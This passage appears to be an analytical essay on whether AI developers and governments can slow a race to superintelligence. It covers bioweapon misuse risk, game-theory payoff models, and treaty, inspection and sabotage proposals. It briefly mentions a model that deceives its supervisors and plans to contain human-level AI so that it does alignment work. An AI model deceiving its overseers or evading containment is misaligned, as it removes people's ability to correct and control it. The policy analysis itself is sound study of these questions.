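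Aum Shinrikyo is an example of what such a group can do without AI. It had money, a headquarters, scientifically trained followers and a strong intent to do harm. In the early 1990s its members tried to produce botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one used in vaccines, and there is no record of anyone falling ill. They did make sarin, a nerve agent. In 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and sickening up to 5,000, according to Torres.

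Aum wanted an apocalypse and fell far short of it, which is usually and fairly taken to show that weapons of mass destruction are harder to make than they look. But Aum mainly lacked practical competence, which an AI model might supply. An expert adviser who was always available could have told its biologists that they had the wrong strain.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much such an adviser helps beginners. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. All participants attempted the same five tasks, which together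 resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given no protocols and had to work out which materials to use.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus (a type common in gene therapy). Four people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five people without AI (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

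AI may still have helped a little. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They had expected many more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect of those models on novices, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

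The trial is weaker still as evidence about the present, because it ran from late June to late August 2025 and AI has improved a great deal since. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which are now well over a year old, and GPT-5 arrived only in the seventh week. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Unlike Aum's members, their participants were novices, who often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one or think of the right follow-up question. A trained biologist who is stuck on one step may gain much more from AI. On the other hand, the participants were given a working laboratory and supplies, which real attackers would have to arrange in secret.

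Misuse is the more serious of the two worries for the next few years, because it requires far less money and the main reassuring evidence is out of date. But if the danger is that terrorists will use what the leading companies build, that is a reason for those companies to show restraint, by building it later or at least releasing it more slowly. Restraint comes too late only for models that people have already downloaded or stolen.

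### How long restraint could last

A supporter of restraint can accept nearly all of the argument above and reply that it only limits how long restraint can last without enforcement. Suppose that five groups could each cause a catastrophe and each has a 1% chance of trying in any given year. The chance that at least one tries is 14% over three years, 40% over ten and 92% over fifty. With numbers like these, a delay of two or three years could still work, but permanent abstention that relies on everyone's good behaviour is hopeless. The count starts only once the groups have acquired the capability, which would probably happen sooner with a faster race at the frontier.

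Bostrom, whose hypothesis supplies much of the case against restraint, takes a similar view of delay. He thinks stopping technological development altogether is unrealistic and would be disastrous if it worked. But he also writes that even if every bad technology is bound to arrive eventually, "it can still be helpful to buy a little time", because the order of arrival matters. Ideally a protective technology comes before the destructive one it guards against, and if it can't, the gap should be as short as possible. A new technology may also need rare skills or equipment for its first few years, when the few people who can use it are much easier to watch.

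Barnett is less optimistic about how much time there is. He thinks governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research as well as on large training runs, because more efficient methods would otherwise let developers train dangerous models on unmonitored hardware. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, he thinks controlling computing hardware would probably stop working. Bostrom's general solution to the apocalyptic residual is more drastic. He describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and computers check the recordings for signs of an attack. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He says almost nothing about the downsides because he considers them well known.

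### Staying ahead to build defences

Those who want careful developers to press on reply that time helps only if someone uses it to build defences, and that the best defences may need the best AI. Stronger models could find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them, or help to detect a new pathogen and design a vaccine. If a malicious group built a superintelligence, perhaps only another superintelligence could stop it. On this view, the defenders' one advantage is that they get the strongest AI first, and careful developers who hold back give that up.

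This is a strong argument for continuing to work on defences, but a weaker one for building superintelligence as fast as possible. Many of the defences Bostrom suggests need no frontier AI, such as background checks in some biological laboratories, or having a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for everyone else. He also warns that destruction may remain easier than protection however advanced technology becomes, in which case a lead would not be enough. The leader's own progress helps attackers too, since each new capability it reaches starts to get cheaper for everyone. And a developer that builds superintelligence to protect the world from terrorists could lose control of it and cause the kind of catastrophe it was trying to prevent.

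Developers can also stay ahead of malicious actors while moving much more slowly than the argument implies. Epoch AI's best guess is that a group with a thousandth of the leader's budget is more than two years behind. A careful developer could therefore stop for several months and still be far ahead of any terrorist, though it might not stay ahead of another company. When a developer says that it cannot slow down because of malicious actors, the pressure comes mostly from its ordinary competitors.

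## The case that restraint by the leading developers can work

Supporters of restraint need to show only that what the leaders do affects how fast or how carefully everyone else works, not that competitors will never race. They have several separate arguments for this, some of which would justify slowing down alone and others only slowing down together.

### A small number of developers

Few organisations can train a frontier model, so few have to agree to restraint. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect the cost of the first superintelligence to limit the field to rich states that control AI companies, data centres and chip factories. They think the United States is best placed and that China may be able to compete. Restraint is much more likely to hold among fewer rivals. In the earlier example of seven independent rivals, each 90% likely to hold back, cutting the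 number to three raises the chance that all of them do so from 48% to 73%.

This shows that an agreement among a few developers could cover the whole frontier, though not that any of them would sign it. The number of developers whose agreement matters may also grow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour restraint, expect better algorithms and hardware eventually to let developers go beyond today's frontier without huge data centres. A pause by the leaders would also add to the number by giving followers time to catch up.

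Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody can easily build up a decisive lead, partly because followers can copy the leaders. This also suggests that followers would slow down once they reached the point where the leaders had stopped. The leaders' restraint would then delay superintelligence somewhat, even if no follower agreed to it.

### A race that nobody wins

A more ambitious argument is that restraint is in each developer's own interest, because there is no point in winning a race to build something that nobody can control. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, makes this argument with three games. In an ordinary arms race, a player loses one unit by building weapons, but takes ten units from the other player if it ends up with more weapons. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does. In the "suicide race", both players lose ten units if either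 builds, so building never benefits either of them. The "safety-or-suicide race" combines the two games. If anyone builds, both players lose ten units with probability *p*, and otherwise the payoffs are the same as in the arms race.

The expected payoffs in the third game are:

- If the rival does not build: 9 − 20*p* for building, and 0 for holding back
- If the rival builds: −1 − 10*p* for building, and −10 for holding back

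Building is always better when the chance of doom is below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other, and above 90% neither should ever build. Grace works through only the 50% case and says the numbers are made up. Extinction is surely much worse than losing to a rival, so one obvious change is to make it a loss of 100 units instead of ten. Mutual restraint then becomes stable once the chance of doom passes about 8%, but neither player has any more reason to hold back alone. A player whose rival is building should still build until the chance reaches 90%, because in this game a second builder adds nothing to the danger.

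In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one of them decides to sprint, thinking he can do it more carefully than someone else in the crowd would. In this situation a second sprinter adds to the danger, so the case for holding back alone is stronger.

People often object that the companies are plainly racing. Grace (2026) answers in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this doesn't show racing is good for them. Cities might hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies did, without knowing whether treasure or soldiers were inside. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that racing must benefit the companies because they are doing it, but it is less help to a developer or state whose rivals are convinced that they will gain by racing.

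Katzke and Futerman apply similar reasoning to states. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival, as supporters of racing believe. They argue that racing would then be extremely dangerous. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the rival project before it succeeds. An advantage that large would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to learn to control it. And a small group that controlled a system capable of defeating foreign armies could also overpower its own government, so an American victory might end American democracy.

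States should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should race only if they expect others to. This is the stag hunt described earlier, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. In their payoff table, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

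That is very little trust, but restraint requires far more in another example from the same paper. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, which it considers equally bad. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state in this position would build. To hold back, it would need to be more than 90% sure that China would hold back too. The trust required depends largely on how safe winning looks. The payoff table makes winning alone nearly worthless, whereas the winner in this example has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster.

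If trust is below the threshold, both sides race in a trust dilemma, just as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman propose that states verify one another's compliance, and they point out that verification need not be perfect because the threshold is always below certainty. They show that cooperation would be stable once established, but not how two states that distrust each other would start cooperating.

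### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to work out how bad losing control would have to be before self-interested states stopped racing. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and pausing makes a state slower. Both states face a 15% chance of catastrophe if the winner raced, and none if it paused. Roussel and colleagues chose 15% partly because, in a survey of over 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

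Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if the winner takes all (*W* = 1). A catastrophe costs each state *C*. If *s* is the chance that a state avoids catastrophe if it wins (1 if it pauses, 0.85 if it races), the expected value to state *i* of competing with state *j* is:

P(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]

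The chance of winning depends on who is ahead, who races and a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. An advantage in capability or speed matters less as uncertainty increases. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) and shows the value of *C* above which each state prefers to pause.

| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Leader pauses if follower pauses | Follower pauses if leader pauses | Leader pauses even if follower races | Follower pauses even if leader races |
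|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 13.8 |
| 90% | 0 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 16.8 |

When the two states are level, both race if *C* is below 1.6, a situation Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust game, in which each does best by copying the other. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which the paper calls Safe Harmony.

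A *C* of 1.6 means that the gap between losing safely and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between losing safely and winning. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than living under a rival's supremacy would give *C* a higher value. Someone who sincerely believes "Better dead than Red" would give it a negative value and race. The threshold for a stable mutual pause falls to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7, or if σ doubles to 0.2, because racing is less attractive when there is less to win or when extra speed does less to secure the win.

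The last row of the table is the most relevant to unilateral restraint. If the leader would win 90% of the time and *C* is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the follower races. The paper's name for this is Subversion, because the follower exploits the leader's caution. The leader's chance of winning falls to 67%, but the risk of catastrophe also falls. It is 15% if both race and about 5% if the leader pauses, since only a win by the follower is then dangerous. In this model, a clear leader can remove two thirds of the danger without anyone's cooperation. When the two are level, a state that pauses alone lowers the risk only to about 12%, because its rival then wins 82% of the time.

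These results depend on the generous assumption that a state that pauses first and then wins has no risk of losing control. If the extra time only halved the risk, pausing would achieve much less. Both states in the model also keep competing, and one eventually builds superintelligence, so the "moratorium" is closer to very careful pacing than to abstention. The model has only two players, who choose once, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would make pausing rational in fewer situations. They also assume that the race ends when one state wins, although the loser might still build an unsafe system of its own.

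States act on their estimates of *C*, and Roussel and colleagues argue that these estimates are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and the government AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it is stronger evidence that people are worried than that governments would give up a lead. Roussel and colleagues themselves conclude that competition still dominates.

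### Time for safety research

Supporters of racing often rely on safety research to make the race survivable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing uses up the time needed for this research. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who distinguishes between the safety range (the level of capability a developer can handle safely) and the capability frontier (the level it has reached). Safety research extends the safety range, while ordinary AI research advances the frontier. The developer is safe as long as the safety range stays ahead of the frontier.

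Much of safety research consists of tests that show when AI capabilities are about to exceed what developers can handle safely. Racing makes even good safety research less valuable, because a developer that cannot stop can do little with such a warning. A company in a close race might find that its next model deceives its supervisors, and release it anyway because a rival is a month behind.

When developers race, researchers have less time to study the models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Suppose a new level arrives every six months, and in that time researchers extend the range of levels they can keep safe by 0.8 of a level. They fall behind by 0.2 of a level each time, so a head start of one level is gone after five new levels. If each level instead lasts nine months and they work at the same rate, they extend the range by 1.2 levels each time and their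 lead grows. A fairly modest slowdown can therefore make the difference between losing and keeping control, although nobody knows the real figures.

The usual objection is that alignment researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI also slows alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, but the illustration still works even if stronger models make researchers faster, because more time at each level allows more research with the models of that level. Amodei now makes much the same case, calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The objection is stronger if a slowdown also cuts money and computing power for safety work, or if useful research requires models that nobody has built yet.

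A bigger difficulty is that each developer has its own safety range and its own frontier, so one that slows down keeps only itself safe, while the world is in danger as soon as any developer goes too far. Publishing safety research can help. In Grace's example, a rival puts everything into capabilities, and half of a developer's safety work carries over to the rival. The developer has a 50% chance of winning if it neglects safety and no chance if it works only on safety. Grace finds that it should still choose safety, even though the rival's values are somewhat worse, because a win by a half-safe rival is better than an unsafe win by the developer. The result depends on the numbers chosen and on the rival using the research. Grace doubts that the model is very good and claims only that the best speed is far from obvious.

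### The race to the top

Amodei thinks a careful company can also change its rivals' behaviour by competing with them, in what he calls a race to the top. The clearest mechanism is recruitment, as described earlier. He says customers and the press sometimes create similar pressure. Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its reports on risk help the public judge the whole industry. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works without anyone organising it, and he thinks people underestimate it for that reason.

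If he is right, a careful leader makes its rivals more careful, but it may not slow them down. A company can copy a testing method or publish a risk report without losing its place, so it has little reason to resist when recruits ask for these things. But a company that slows down could lose the lead that attracts recruits and customers.

A company also has to stay near the front to have this influence, and Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate", and because a company can set an example from second place. Amodei answers that a company in second place sets a weaker example.

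In the illustration using levels, leading by example may increase the safety work that the industry does each month, but it also shortens the time spent at each level. Roughly, if Anthropic's presence at the front speeds up the field by 20%, its example has to raise the industry's useful monthly safety work by more than 20% to do any good on balance. Nobody has measured either quantity, and Amodei's evidence from recruiting bears only on the increase in safety work.

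Some of the people who know the "race to the top" strategy best think it has failed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Several Anthropic employees publicly supported his post, including Evan Hubinger, a safety lead, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Their protest is a reason to doubt that the race to the top has produced restraint so far, but it also suggests that staff could reward a company for slowing down if enough of them came to care about it.

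### Restraint as a signal

A developer that slows down also gives its rivals and governments evidence about the danger. Any company can say that its technology might kill everyone, and critics have accused Anthropic of saying so for publicity, but the warning is harder to dismiss when the company gives up revenue or part of its lead. In the moratorium model, that sacrifice might persuade other states to raise their estimate of *C*.

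Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for restraint depends on one state's restraint influencing its rivals. After allowing for the dangers of a race and for doubts about the winner's advantage, they assign a state a payoff of 3 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Whatever the rival does, racing is then never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. They still recommend restraint because they believe that a state which holds back makes its rivals "substantially less likely to race". They add that racing may convince rivals that mutual restraint is impossible.

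Their payoffs imply how large this effect has to be. Suppose the rival would hold back with probability *a* if we race and *b* if we hold back. Racing is worth 1 + 2*a* and restraint 3*b*, so restraint is better when *b* > (1 + 2*a*)/3. If the rival has a 20% chance of holding back when we race, our restraint must raise that chance to more than about 47%. A superpower's example could plausibly have such an effect over several years of diplomacy. A single company's pause for a few months seems much less likely to move a foreign government that far.

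Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum based their 2025 case partly on the claim that no race to AGI had yet begun. Governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were giving away many of their best models. Avoiding a race is easier than stopping one, so restraint may have been a more effective signal then than it would be in late 2026.

Rivals may also misread American restraint. Bauschard warns that a huge American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought AGI was near. A slowdown that America openly designs to preserve its lead may do little to reassure them.

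### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

Amodei's plan of September 2026 draws on most of these arguments. It has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives a team from an outside organisation, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
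2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Nolan reports that these would start with matters on which everyone's interests agree, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

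Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately, regardless of what others did. The evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. This step would let rivals see whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, which is what players in a trust dilemma need, though it does not itself slow anything down. According to Karpf, both Altman and Elon Musk at first responded favourably to the plan.

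Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators who can only publish their findings are weaker. They would still be useful if the main problem is that companies distrust one another, but publicity alone may not stop a company that has decided it would rather win the race.

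The second step limits how much anyone slows down. Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, he fears, China could pull ahead, take the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid and, if it survived them, dominate democracies militarily. The Toda Peace Institute had already criticised his earlier focus on democracies, arguing that risks this large call for rules that extend beyond a single coalition and involve the United Nations. The third step partly answers this criticism, but Amodei doubts how far such agreements can go.

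The same fear of authoritarian states is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full stop. Another is that he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He also rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he believes that developers' choices determine the risk and that the right ones can make it very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and the plan depends heavily on it. If a year or two of extra work is enough to make superintelligence safe, the democracies' lead might be long enough to cover the delay. If it takes many years, as Lifland expects, only an agreement with China could provide the remaining time.

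## The case that only agreements enforced by governments are enough

A developer can slow down only as much as its lead allows. If making superintelligence safe takes longer than that, someone has to slow down its rivals too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a way to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want governments to halt progress everywhere, potentially for decades, until alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that the researchers' methods would work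 on a superintelligence.

They admit that governments do not yet want such an agreement, but argue that it would work if governments wanted it. They have drafted all 15 articles to show how.

### Who joins and what they give up

The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which would make decisions by consensus. A technical body under the council would keep a register of chips and oversee AI training. Other countries could join, but the council would not have to follow their recommendations. They would still have a strong reason to join, because members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders.

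The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** members ban the run.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** the developer must disclose its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing.
- **Below 10²²:** the developer needs no approval.

These limits are so low that 50 to 100 models had already passed the maximum by mid-2025, and the notable models that Epoch AI counts as using more than 10²⁶ operations used at least a hundred times the maximum. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they limit computing instead and leave a wide margin. The technical body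 could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

A limit on computing would not stay effective for long if research continued. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 200 years on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year. After five years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten months. Epoch AI considers a tenfold yearly reduction most likely, which would cut the time to about ten weeks after three years.

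Members would therefore also ban or supervise research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions would also cover research on better AI chips and on ways to spread training across many small sites, where it would be harder to detect. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

### What inspectors could detect

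Under the draft, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the 10²⁴ limit, and when Scher and colleagues think governments could finish registering them all.

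| Size of cluster (in H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by | Evidence most useful to foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, electricity use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
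| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | – |

The most dangerous clusters are the easiest to find. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city, and its transmission lines show up in satellite images. Most AI chips are in a fairly small number of large facilities, so inspectors could cover most of the chips in the first few days. Small clusters are much harder to find. The draft gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, although Scher and colleagues expect the smallest ones to take two years. They also think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and sales records would not show where those are.

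Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what the chips are being used for. Training a model requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished one does, so inspectors could insist on connections that are fast enough to run models but too slow to train them. They could also measure power use and rerun some declared jobs to check that the operator described them honestly. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chips with secure built-in monitoring would make inspection easier, but Scher and colleagues think these are probably two to five years away.

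An agreement signed now would probably have to be stricter about existing models than the draft is. The draft lets people keep running them because, in August 2025, those models did not seem capable enough to speed up AI research substantially. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has changed. Scher and colleagues write that once AI can do much of the work of AI development, governments must control how people use models as well as how they train them, which requires more invasive monitoring.

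Algorithmic research is the hardest thing to detect, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it. The draft relies mainly on the fact that few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments would interview such people, keep track of where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that training runs above 10²² operations used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research.

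These measures would probably expose a large secret programme and discourage most law-abiding researchers. They would do much less against a small team working on an approach that needs little hardware, and Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would fail if such an approach succeeded.

### States that refuse

A state that stayed out of the agreement would lose access to AI chips. If it tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and stop once the threat ended, and they could not use the attack to seize territory or change the government. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the others could still attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

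Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that no government that understood this threat would reject a ban, because its own leaders would die too. They point out that North Korea defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them. A leader who did not believe in the danger would still face a coalition of major powers that did, and that had made clear it would defend itself. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could mean military force, or even war.

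North Korea is an awkward example for those who argue that only agreements enforced by governments are enough. It has refrained from using its nuclear weapons, but it built them despite sanctions, and with superintelligence, building it would be the fatal step.

Their answer also depends on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a state might be reckless enough to proceed if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Scher and colleagues think that a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments halt. If both are right, a fairly small difference in leaders' estimates of the risk could decide whether a country joins an agreement or races.

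Enforcement would be most credible against weak states. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so nobody could bomb either to force it to comply without risking a catastrophe. Each could also block an inspection of a suspected secret site on its territory, because the draft requires the council's consensus. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would continue to spy on each other. A member with credible evidence of a violation could act without waiting for the council. But the agreement between its two most important members would ultimately depend on each side's fear of what the other might do.

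### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that this fear could prevent a race to superintelligence without a treaty. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks. If one state appeared close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating if necessary to missile strikes on data centres. Since every state could expect this, none would gain by trying. They think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

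This approach has the advantage that states don't need to trust one another or agree on how dangerous AI is. Even a government that wasn't worried about losing control of AI would have a reason to stop a rival from winning the race.

Sabotage also seems feasible for now. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report which concluded that existing weaknesses could doom an American superintelligence project from the start. But the report recommended fixing those weaknesses, and a state that secured its data centres well enough would have little to fear from covert attacks. Its rivals would then have to either bomb a nuclear power or let it reach superintelligence first.

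States can't sabotage a project they haven't found, so deterrence requires much of the same intelligence as a treaty, but without declared sites or inspectors to help gather it. States would also need to recognise when a rival was getting too close to superintelligence. That would be hard because AI capabilities improve gradually, and the early stages of a bid for superintelligence look much like ordinary commercial development. States could start an unnecessary war by attacking too early, or fail to stop the project by attacking too late.

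### Pausing, negotiating and a fallback

The AI Futures Project would combine negotiation with deterrence. The pause Lifland recommends is meant to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. In the talks that followed, he would accept either the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues, which his group calls Plan S, or the group's own Plan A. If China insisted on racing, he would fall back on Plan B, in which the United States resumes development as slowly as it can without losing the race and tries to slow China down.

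The group published Plan A in July 2026 as a scenario called *AI 2040*. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both could audit. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities until AI matched the best human experts in the mid-2030s. At that point they would stop raising it and use these systems, confined to secure data centres, to work on alignment. Superintelligence would follow in about 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

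Alexander worries about going too slowly as well as too fast, because political agreements rarely last and a slower pace would give hidden projects more time to succeed. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the other 1.5% in secret would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That estimate seems to require much slower progress in efficiency than today's. Suppose a country would need all of its chips to reach superintelligence with current methods. With only 1.5% of them, it would need methods about 67 times as efficient. That would take 3.8 years if efficiency improved threefold each year, and 1.8 years if it improved tenfold. It would take ten years only if efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year. A small secret team would probably improve its methods more slowly than today's whole industry does. But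 Plan A requires developers to publish their research, so the team could also use other developers' discoveries.

Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether people can safely use human-level AI to solve alignment. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because the first systems that can do so might be impossible to control or too weak to solve alignment. The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on containing those systems well enough to get useful work out of them. A secret project would also be more dangerous under a complete halt, because it could eventually overtake everyone, whereas under Plan A the legal projects would keep advancing and could stay ahead of it.

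Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to punish cheating, so both countries would lose their data centres if either broke the agreement. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes this as a version of the sabotage strategy. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this deterrent would be fragile. The United States could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before it lost its data centres, so China would not catch up. The two countries would have to destroy chip factories too. Both would also have to remain convinced, through changes of president and public mood, that a very fast race was unacceptable. A government that was unsure and took a few days to decide might respond too late.

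If America's lead is only about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, China could catch up during the opening pause, long before the negotiations ended. The START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent talks. China might therefore choose to keep talking while it closed the gap. Alexander thinks China would want a deal because it is losing and would prefer an enforced tie to defeat. That incentive would weaken as the American pause went on, unless China believed the United States would soon move to Plan B.

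### Small malicious groups

None of these schemes could deter a group that doesn't mind dying, so they can only deny it the means to build dangerous AI, which is easier while that requires a large data centre. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a terrorist group could not openly buy enough chips to train a frontier model, and would need years to train even a much weaker one on a cluster small enough to escape registration.

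The group could still use an open-weight model that someone has already released. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from running models they have downloaded. Their limit on further training would prevent large improvements to these models, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power. A halt would therefore stop downloadable models from becoming more dangerous but would not make existing ones safer, which is a reason to halt early.

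Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect sabotage to deter terrorists, so they also propose nonproliferation, modelled on controls over materials for weapons of mass destruction. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would protect their models from theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. These measures could help even if the great powers never signed a treaty, because no government wants terrorists to have such weapons. But the measures would not stop a government from running its own superintelligence project, and the scale of chip smuggling suggests that some buyers would evade the controls.

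Alexander concedes that once somebody can train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's hardware, no agreement between countries that distrust each other can work, because anyone could hide the few machines needed. He expects it to take decades to reach that point and wants alignment solved first. If researchers found a much more efficient training method sooner, the only protection would be the research ban proposed by Scher and colleagues, which is the part of their agreement that inspectors would find hardest to enforce.

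### The costs of enforcement

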